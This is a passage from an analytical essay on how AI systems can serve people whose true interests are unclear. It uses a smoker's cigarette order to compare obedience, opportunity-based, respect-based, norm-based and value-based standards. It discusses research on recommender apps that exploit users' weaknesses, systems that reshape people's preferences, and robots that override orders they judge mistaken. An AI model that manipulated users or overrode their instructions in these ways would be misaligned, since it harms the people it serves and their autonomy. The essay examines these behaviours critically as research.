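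The example also shows a limit to the argument. When the unlikely explanation has a very low probability, the machine will only choose a habit that does Omar very little harm under the likely explanation. Here he loses 0.2 points out of 60, though the actual harm could be large if the machine is wrong about how much the habit harms him. Most people would object to the manipulation, which the model leaves out. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that it doesn't capture "mental integrity" or "self-determination".

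The problem is worse if Omar isn't fully rational. Suppose he means to practise every evening but often watches television instead, so his evenings are worth only 45 to him. The machine could then gain 15 points by taking control of his behaviour and making him practise. It could reach this conclusion with only a correct belief about what he wants, without an improbable theory about gems. Berlin warned of rulers who reason this way.

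Armstrong and Mindermann define *overriding* a person's wants as putting him in a situation where his behaviour serves those wants poorly. This distinguishes an informative advertisement from a manipulative one, provided we already know what the person wants. But, oddly, leaving Omar in front of the television also counts as overriding his wants. To say that the machine should have left him alone, we need a reason to treat that as the normal case, which the definition doesn't provide.

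### Is it safer for a machine to know our wants or our weaknesses?

Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, argue that it is more dangerous for a machine to learn how people go wrong than to learn what they want. A machine that has learned only someone's wants has to offer her something she values to achieve its goal, while one that has learned only her weaknesses has to exploit them.

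They illustrate this with a simulated app that picks one video a day from a list of 1,000 and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Each video has five features that appeal to her tastes, such as its genre and story, and five that exploit her weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. She finishes it with probability exp(−*a* − *b*), where *a* measures how badly it matches her tastes and *b* how badly it matches her weaknesses. Watching it is worth 10 − 100*a* to her, and doing something else is worth 0.

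Suppose *a* is 0.05 and *b* is 0.6 for a documentary, and *a* is 0.15 and *b* is 0.05 for a cliffhanger. She would have a 52 per cent chance of finishing the documentary and would gain 5 from it. She would have an 82 per cent chance of finishing the cliffhanger and would lose 5 from it. The app picks the cliffhanger because she is more likely to finish it.

In the simulation, an app with information on both its users' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77 per cent of videos and left them worse off by about 2.4. An app that always showed the video that best fitted their tastes got them to finish only about 46 per cent but left them better off by about 3. Apps with information on only tastes or only weaknesses were equally good at getting people to finish videos, but the one with information on tastes did less harm at first. As these two apps learned from what people watched,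 both came to behave like the app that had both kinds of information.

This last result suggests that a system's goal matters more than its knowledge of users. The app's knowledge of people's tastes protected them only until it had learned their weaknesses, because its goal was always to get videos watched. A system with a better goal could use the same knowledge to help, for instance by warning the naive walker in Evans and colleagues' example that her route to the vegetarian café passes a donut shop.

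Gorman and Armstrong recommend that machines learn people's values directly, instead of first learning their biases and then using those to infer their values. But Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a machine can't learn values from behaviour without some assumption about biases. Gorman and Armstrong accept this, and propose adding assumptions about values by hand or from labelled examples. Someone would then have to decide whether a love of cliffhangers is a taste or a weakness. In the simulation, the answer is fixed in advance.

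### When the wants themselves change

Omar's notifications changed what he did, but probably not what he wanted. Technology can also help change what people want. Kanwal and Tran (2026) write in *Constructive Alignment* that a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan. They argue that AI research usually treats preferences as fixed targets, although people form many of their preferences through their activities and the tools they use.

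This leaves a system with no single set of wants to serve. Suppose Rosa enjoys history documentaries at 6 out of 10 and quiz clips at 4. An app shows her only clips for a few months, and afterwards she enjoys clips at 8 and documentaries at 3. Clips are the worse choice by her earlier tastes and the better choice by her later ones. An app designed to maximise her enjoyment each day, judged by her tastes that day, can do better by changing those tastes if the change is quick enough, because it can then give her an 8 when the most it could give her before was a 6.

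Judging by Rosa's earlier tastes avoids this, but it would also count against a music teacher who gets her to love an opera she used to find dull. Kanwal and Tran point out that schools and public health campaigns shape people's preferences on purpose, often with general approval. They propose judging the process that changes someone's preferences by asking, among other things, whether she endorses the change on reflection, whether it rests on true beliefs, and whether anyone manipulated her. These are sensible questions, but if we ask Rosa now whether she endorses the change, she will answer as someone who already likes clips.

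It is unclear how much today's systems change people's lasting preferences. Milli and colleagues cite experiments by Andrew Guess and others, who changed how Facebook and Instagram ranked posts and, between two weeks and three months later, found no significant effect on how people felt about the other side of politics. But political loyalties may be unusually hard to shift. In research that Kanwal and Tran review, people often came to value something more after choosing it, mainly when their preferences had been weak or uncertain. If that holds for recommendations too, an app will most influence people whose wishes are vague, and their later choices will look like a clear preference.

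### When choices are still the best guide

Clicks can still be a useful guide to users' interests. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that maximising engagement is close to the best policy if no content hooks people much and all of it is about equally valuable. If the probability of hooking Leila never exceeded 5 per cent and every video's value were between 2.95 and 3.05, a company that maximised her watch time would reduce the value she gets by less than 0.7 out of roughly 10. They compare such content to salad, which a host can safely bring more of when guests finish it. A company can use occasional surveys to check whether its own content is more like salad or chips.

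Her decision to open the app is also better evidence of her interests than her decision to keep watching, because in the model only her reflective self decides whether to open it. But that decision shows the company only that the visit is worth something to her, not how much, since she keeps coming back whether it is worth 10 or 1.

Critics who distrust choices can also be too quick to blame recommendations. Milli and colleagues review studies which found that viewers of extreme political channels on YouTube often arrived through links on other sites or their own subscriptions, rather than being led there step by step by recommendations, as many people had believed. We may think these viewers are making a mistake, but it is hard to argue that the choice was not theirs.

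Designers who stop relying on users' choices have to rely on something else, which may be their own taste. Cheng and colleagues note that the human advice in their comparison probably reflects American norms. Someone from a culture where relatives are expected to give way to their elders might find the forum's verdicts as strange as the chatbot's flattery. Milli and colleagues tried a version of their feed that, when a user wanted two tweets equally, gave priority to the one less hostile to political opponents. This greatly reduced hostility without showing people more tweets from their own side. The method intervenes little, since it never overrules a stated wish, but the preference for civility still comes from the researchers.

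OpenAI's testers were right about the flattering update. But if a company always trusted its testers over its users, it could remove a joke that the testers found vulgar even though users loved it. Sharma and colleagues warn that an assistant can also disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, even when its intentions are good.

Suppose two people each ask a chatbot to write a message ending a relationship, and both give the result a thumbs-up. A month later, one says the message wasn't really from her, and the other says it put into words what she had been trying to say for a year. Telling both to find their own words instead would have helped the first person but failed the second, and the chatbot couldn't have known which was which when they asked.

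## How can an AI help people whose true interests it cannot establish?

In September, Ruth tells her AI assistant that she wants to quit smoking. In October, she asks it to order a carton of cigarettes. She may be giving in to a craving, or she may have changed her mind, decided to cut down slowly, or promised the carton to a friend. Waiting until the assistant knows why is also a decision, because she goes without cigarettes in the meantime.

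Philosophers, economists and computer scientists have proposed several standards for acting well when a person's true interests can't be established. Each replaces the question of what Ruth really wants with one that should be easier to answer, though some of these questions are much easier than others.

### Obeying orders

The simplest standard is for the AI to do what the person says. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) works out what the person loses under this standard. In the paper's model, a person repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions. The robot aims only to get her what she wants, but it doesn't know what that is. It can obey each order, or it can estimate what she wants from all her orders so far and take the action that looks best by that estimate.

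If Ruth never makes mistakes in her orders, the best possible robot always obeys her. If she makes random mistakes, with worse ones rarer, the best robot sometimes disobeys and does better on average than an obedient one. Suppose she asks for the wrong milk one morning in eight. An obedient robot brings the wrong milk on those mornings, while a robot that has learned which milk she likes can bring the right one every day. The more mistakes she makes, the more the robot eventually gains by acting on what it has learned about her preferences, but it also learns more slowly because her orders are a less reliable guide.

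All of this assumes that the robot models the person correctly. Suppose Ruth orders cigarettes for nine weeks and nicotine gum in the tenth. An assistant that expects only random mistakes will infer that she prefers cigarettes, treat the gum as a mistake, and send cigarettes instead. If a craving produced the first nine orders, the assistant has overridden the only order that was in her interest.

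Milli and colleagues also studied what happens when the robot doesn't know about something a person cares about. They describe each action by a list of features and assume that the action's value is a weighted sum of them, with only the weights unknown. Suppose Ruth can order no packs of cigarettes, one or two, and the only feature in the assistant's model is the number of cigarettes. In this model, two packs are best if she likes cigarettes and none is best if she dislikes them. She may order one pack because she is cutting down slowly, but one pack is never best in the model, so the assistant will never obey that order.

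In simulations, robots whose models lacked relevant features disobeyed too often, and some did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed.

As with Ben's snacks, if the robot looks only for the wants that make her orders most probable, misjudging how often she slips needn't change which option looks best. If it also considers which wants were plausible before it saw her orders, the same misjudgment can lead it wrong, because it will give her orders too much or too little weight.

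Milli and colleagues suggest a safeguard. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks whether some set of wants in its model would explain each one. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying. This worked well in the simulations, but it wouldn't detect Ruth's cravings, because a liking for cigarettes fully explains her orders.

They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. That is a sensible default while the models are poor. An obedient assistant doesn't have to infer what Ruth wants, but it must decide what counts as an order. If "I want to quit" was an instruction, she has given two conflicting instructions, and the assistant can't obey both. Following the latest one assumes that her October judgement takes priority over her September one.

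### Keeping her options open

Robert Sugden doubts that people have consistent preferences beneath their mistakes, and thinks we should stop looking for them. In *The opportunity criterion* (2004), he proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people. One set of options gives a person more opportunity than another if it contains everything in the other and also something she might conceivably want to choose. He counts the added opportunity as good for her whatever she chooses, even if her choices are inconsistent.

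A whole economy needs a more complicated criterion, because there isn't enough of everything for everyone to have whatever they might want. Sugden (2016), in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity*, requires first that every purchase people choose to make is matched by a sale. Second, any other workable combination of trades that the arrangement rules out must be one that would leave at least one person with less money than she could have had for the same goods. He proves that competitive markets meet this criterion even when people's choices depend on how the options are presented.

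Sugden came to this view partly through debates about liberty. In one example, Bill would like to stay single and keep Annie as a friend, but he would rather marry her than have her marry Charlie. He proposes and she accepts. Suppose liberty meant that nobody who would prefer everyone to stay single ends up married. Then this marriage would violate Bill's liberty, even though he freely chose it. Sugden concludes that liberty depends on how people's choices determine what happens, and that we needn't rank the results by people's preferences. By this standard, Ruth's order should determine whether the cigarettes arrive.

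An assistant would reduce her opportunities by hiding cigarettes from her search results, and increase them by adding nicotine patches or the number of a clinic. But the criterion doesn't determine what the assistant should put first, because reordering a list doesn't change what is on it. It is also little help in choosing between lists. Fumagalli (2022) objects in *Preferences versus opportunities* that Sugden's approach can compare two sets of options only when one contains the other. Most filtering involves choosing between sets that don't meet this condition. If an assistant can show ten products out of a thousand, for example, the ten cheapest will usually not be the same as the ten healthiest, so neither list will contain the other.

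Showing her all thousand options might also make her choose worse. According to *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* (Collins, 2018), Sugden finds much of the worry about having too many options condescending, but he accepts that long menus of pension or insurance plans lead to poorer choices. His remedies, such as clear prices, calorie counts on menus, and cooling-off periods for offers that expire quickly, add to what people know and can do. He wouldn't say that calorie counts had failed if people kept buying high-calorie food. Similarly, an assistant could tell Ruth what a year of cigarettes costs and let her cancel her order until the parcel leaves the warehouse.

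Addiction is a harder case. Collins quotes Sugden on Jane, who makes a New Year's resolution to drink less and later has an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Defenders of nudging treat the resolution as her true preference, but Sugden replies that New Year has its own cues that encourage people to make resolutions. He sees the extra glass as "a change of mind" rather than a failure of self-control. He would think differently if Jane admitted in the restaurant that the resolution expressed what she really wanted.

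Suppose Ruth says as she orders cigarettes, "I know I'll hate myself for this, but I can't bear it." She hasn't changed her mind, and Sugden's reply to the defenders of nudging doesn't apply to her. But she might still want to choose the cigarettes, so removing them would reduce her opportunities.

*A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics* raises the different objection that people also care about how decisions come about, because they value a sense of agency. An assistant that correctly predicted Ruth's next order and placed it for her might leave all her options open, since she could send the parcel back, but she would no longer be the one deciding.

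Sugden's criterion avoids the identification problem more completely than any other standard considered here, because applying it doesn't require knowing what Ruth wants. It avoids the problem by leaving most of the assistant's questions unanswered. It also assumes that she is a responsible agent who identifies with her own actions, "past, present, and future" (Sugden, quoted in Fumagalli), which may not be true of someone who says "I'll hate myself for this".

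### Respecting choices and preferences together

The philosopher Kalle Grill thinks Sugden's view of the person undermines itself. A woman who says she identifies with everything she does has reached this view by reflecting on her life, so a reflective part of her must be doing the identifying. That part knows that many of her choices were mistakes, and has little reason to identify with all of them.

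Grill argues in *Respect for what?* that we should respect people's choices and their preferences separately. If a vegetarian picks up a beef wrap by mistake, his colleague has good reason to intervene, but Grill thinks taking the wrap from his hand and replacing it with hummus would still be somewhat disrespectful. Suppose instead that we have to lend a jacket to a hiker who always prefers trendy jackets to windproof ones. She isn't choosing anything, and the windproof jacket would be better for her, but Grill thinks her preference gives us some reason to lend her the trendy one.

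He distinguishes three things that deserve respect:

| What deserves respect | Grill's definition | Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | What she does, believing that she could do something else | She asks for cigarettes |
| Actual preferences | All her overall evaluations, weighted by what she would sacrifice for them | She wants to smoke this week, to be rid of the habit, and perhaps to be left alone |
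| True preferences | The actual preferences that remain after we drop the weakest ones until the rest can all be satisfied together | Depends on what she meant by quitting |

Grill's account of true preferences is less idealised than theories based on what a person would want if she knew everything. Grill adds no new preferences and only removes some the person already has. If Ruth wants harmless cigarettes, that preference can't be satisfied, so it isn't a true one.

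When the three conflict, Grill gives a person's true preferences more weight than her other actual preferences of the same strength. A choice counts for more if it is central to her life plans, and a preference counts for more if she would give up more to satisfy it. If her true preferences weakly favor one option and her actual preferences, taken together, strongly favor another, he would follow the actual preferences. Overriding a choice is morally regrettable even when it is justified. Beyond this, he doubts there is a principled way to balance the three.

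Suppose Ruth would pay $30 to smoke this week and $100 to have quit by winter. If the carton would keep her smoking, her actual preferences favour quitting by $70. But during a craving she might pay $150 for the cigarettes, and her preferences would then favour smoking by $50. As with the students' coffee mugs, we would have to decide which of her valuations to use, and Grill's definition of strength doesn't specify one.

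The filter for true preferences has a similar gap. Ruth can smoke this week and still be free of the habit by winter, so the assistant doesn't have to drop either preference. But if she meant in September that she would never smoke again, the two preferences conflict, and the assistant has to drop the weaker one. The result depends on how the assistant interprets a remark that Ruth may not have thought through.

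Grill's approach can also justify a lot of interference. He considers an unconscious Jehovah's Witness who needs a blood transfusion and carries a card refusing one. The card records the patient's choice, and the patient probably prefers not to have the transfusion. But many Witnesses expect to live forever in a future paradise on Earth. Grill thinks this hope can't be satisfied, so it isn't a true preference, and without it the wish to recover may be stronger than the wish to avoid a transfusion. He concludes that respect for the patient's true preferences gives doctors some reason to transfuse, even against the patient's choice. Berlin warned of this sort of reasoning. An assistant that used the filter would also have to judge the beliefs of everyone it served.

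Grill's standard therefore doesn't solve the identification problem, but it makes it harder to disregard any of the three. An assistant that follows the standard can't treat Ruth's order as worthless just because it thinks she is addicted, or ignore her wish to quit just because she has placed an order.

### What would a good assistant do?

Most research on making AI systems act on human values still relies on preferences. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Their sample probably overrepresents work based on preferences, because they collected papers that cite at least one of four influential ones, including a well-known paper on learning from human preferences.

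Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, reject this approach. They argue that preferences change with context and over time, and that people construct them from reasons and values when they have to decide. Learning a single scale of reward may make sense for a narrow task in which people are willing to trade everything off, but a general assistant has no such scale to learn. They propose that AI systems follow the norms appropriate to their social roles, as we expect a nurse or an accountant to do, and that everyone with a stake in a system should negotiate those norms.

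Under this proposal, different systems could respond differently to Ruth's order. An online shop might check her age and sell her the cigarettes. An app she had installed to help her stop smoking might refuse. A general assistant might do what a good human assistant probably would, which is to say, "You mentioned that you wanted to quit. Do you still want these?" and then do as she asked.

These norms are much easier to learn than Ruth's reward function. People write them down, argue about them in public and complain when someone breaks them, so nobody has to infer them from Ruth's purchases. She can also know in advance what the assistant will do.

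But many professional norms refer back to the client's interests. If a good assistant is supposed to act "in the user's best interests", it still has to work out what those interests are. A norm can avoid this by specifying an action, such as mentioning a user's earlier resolution once and then complying. Its writers must still decide how far assistants should interfere with smokers in general, and they may get it wrong for Ruth. They may also disagree. Doctors, tobacco companies and smokers all have a stake in the rule, and it isn't obvious whose agreement should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard norms as something people have to agree on, so on their view settling such disputes requires a fair procedure but not knowledge of Ruth's true interests.

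### Asking for her reasons

Tan Zhi-Xuan is also a lead author of *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which objects that a ranking shows that someone puts A above B but not why. If a woman puts her career before her relationships, the ranking is the same whether she is ambitious or her family is pressuring her. Written principles, such as those AI companies publish for their models, can include reasons, but Edelman and colleagues think they lack the structure needed to apply those reasons reliably in new situations.

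One proposal is to use "thick" models of value, which represent what people care about, why they care about it, and the social norms around it. Such a model should be able to distinguish lasting values from tastes, fads and addictions, represent shared commitments, and apply to situations nobody anticipated when the values were recorded.

Suppose Ruth said in September that she wanted to quit smoking because she was training for a race, and the race took place last Saturday. An assistant that relied only on her ranking of quitting above smoking would discourage her from smoking, even though her reason for quitting has lapsed. If she had said she wanted to live to see her grandchildren grow up, that reason would still apply in October, and the assistant could fairly remind her of it. If the assistant knows her reasons, she can also correct it more easily by explaining which one no longer holds.

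Edelman and colleagues criticise economists who try to clean up preferences for relying on outside judgements about which choices to exclude, but their own proposal relies on such judgements too. They want to separate addictions from what "most people would recognize as legitimate values", such as love and community. Ruth may smoke on the balcony every Friday with her oldest friend and say that those ten minutes are the best part of her week. Most people would recognise friendship as a value and smoking as an addiction, but her Friday cigarette involves both. Theorem 1 covers what people say as well as what they do, so the assistant also has to assume that the reasons Ruth gives are her real ones and that she didn't invent them afterwards.

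They admit that thick models are "still mostly theoretical". They also propose aligning companies, markets and governments with people's values along with the AI systems, which is the part of the proposal their paper's title refers to. Even an assistant with a perfect model of Ruth's reasons might encourage her to smoke if its maker earned a commission on every carton.

### Governing how her wants change

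The assistant's response may also affect what Ruth wants next month. Cigarettes that arrive within the hour could strengthen her habit, while repeated reminders could strengthen her resolve to quit or make her resent the idea. Kanwal and Tran therefore treat alignment as a problem of control over time, in which engineers have to regulate how a system influences people's preferences as well as what it does for them.

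Kanwal and Tran divide a person's preferences into four layers. Ruth, for example, has short-term wants, such as a cigarette now; practical goals, such as getting through a stressful week; an identity, perhaps as someone who used to smoke; and abstract values, such as health. All of these can change, at different speeds and in different directions. Kanwal and Tran add two conditions to their tests of reflective endorsement, true beliefs and freedom from manipulation: a person's values should stay coherent as they develop, and the system should empower the person when the future is uncertain.

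This approach addresses manipulation, which the others mostly ignore. An assistant could reduce the conflict between Ruth's orders and her resolution by wearing the resolution down until she became a contented smoker who never mentioned quitting. Her choices, preferences and stated reasons might then all agree, but we could still use these tests to object that the assistant had manipulated her.

But the approach also requires the assistant to know more. Even one fixed reward function can't be inferred from behaviour without assumptions, and here the assistant must infer four layers that change over time and respond to the assistant itself. If Ruth stops mentioning her plan to quit, she may have lost interest or she may be embarrassed. The approach also needs more normative assumptions. Kanwal and Tran note that public health bodies treat the wish to smoke as a product of misinformation, addiction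 and exposure, and therefore as a legitimate target for intervention. Such intervention is easier to accept from a public campaign, which everyone can see and criticise, than from a private assistant that adjusts its influence to one person's weaknesses. An assistant that shapes people's wants by a standard they don't share would have more power over them than one that merely refused an order.

### An instruction to refuse

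Suppose that in September Ruth had gone further and said, "If I ask you for cigarettes, don't order them." The assistant no longer has to guess whether she wanted its help, but the proposals now differ on what it should do.

In Milli and colleagues' model, each order concerns only the present step, so an obedient robot follows the latest one. By Sugden's criterion, refusing takes away an option that Ruth has in October, but an assistant that would never refuse takes away her option in September to commit herself in advance. She can't have both, and neither set of options contains the other. Grill would count both instructions as choices and give more weight to whichever is more central to her life, which is probably the first. By the norms of a good assistant, someone who agreed to refuse should at least not give in as soon as she asks.

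This conflict arises partly because Ruth's instruction didn't say how long it should last or how she could cancel it. The gamblers' panic button is clearer because it works for a fixed period. Ruth and the assistant could agree that it will refuse for three months, and that if she cancels, it will stop refusing 24 hours later. A craving would usually pass in that time, and if she had really changed her mind, she would have to wait a day.

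The delay still gives more weight to what she wants for a whole day than to what she wants for an hour. This is a normative assumption like the others, but she accepts it herself, for her own cigarettes, and can change her mind. The assistant could offer the arrangement when she first mentions quitting. It would have to word the offer carefully, because a default of three months might lead her to agree to a longer arrangement than she wanted. If she declines, the assistant learns that she didn't want to be stopped by force, though she may still welcome a reminder.
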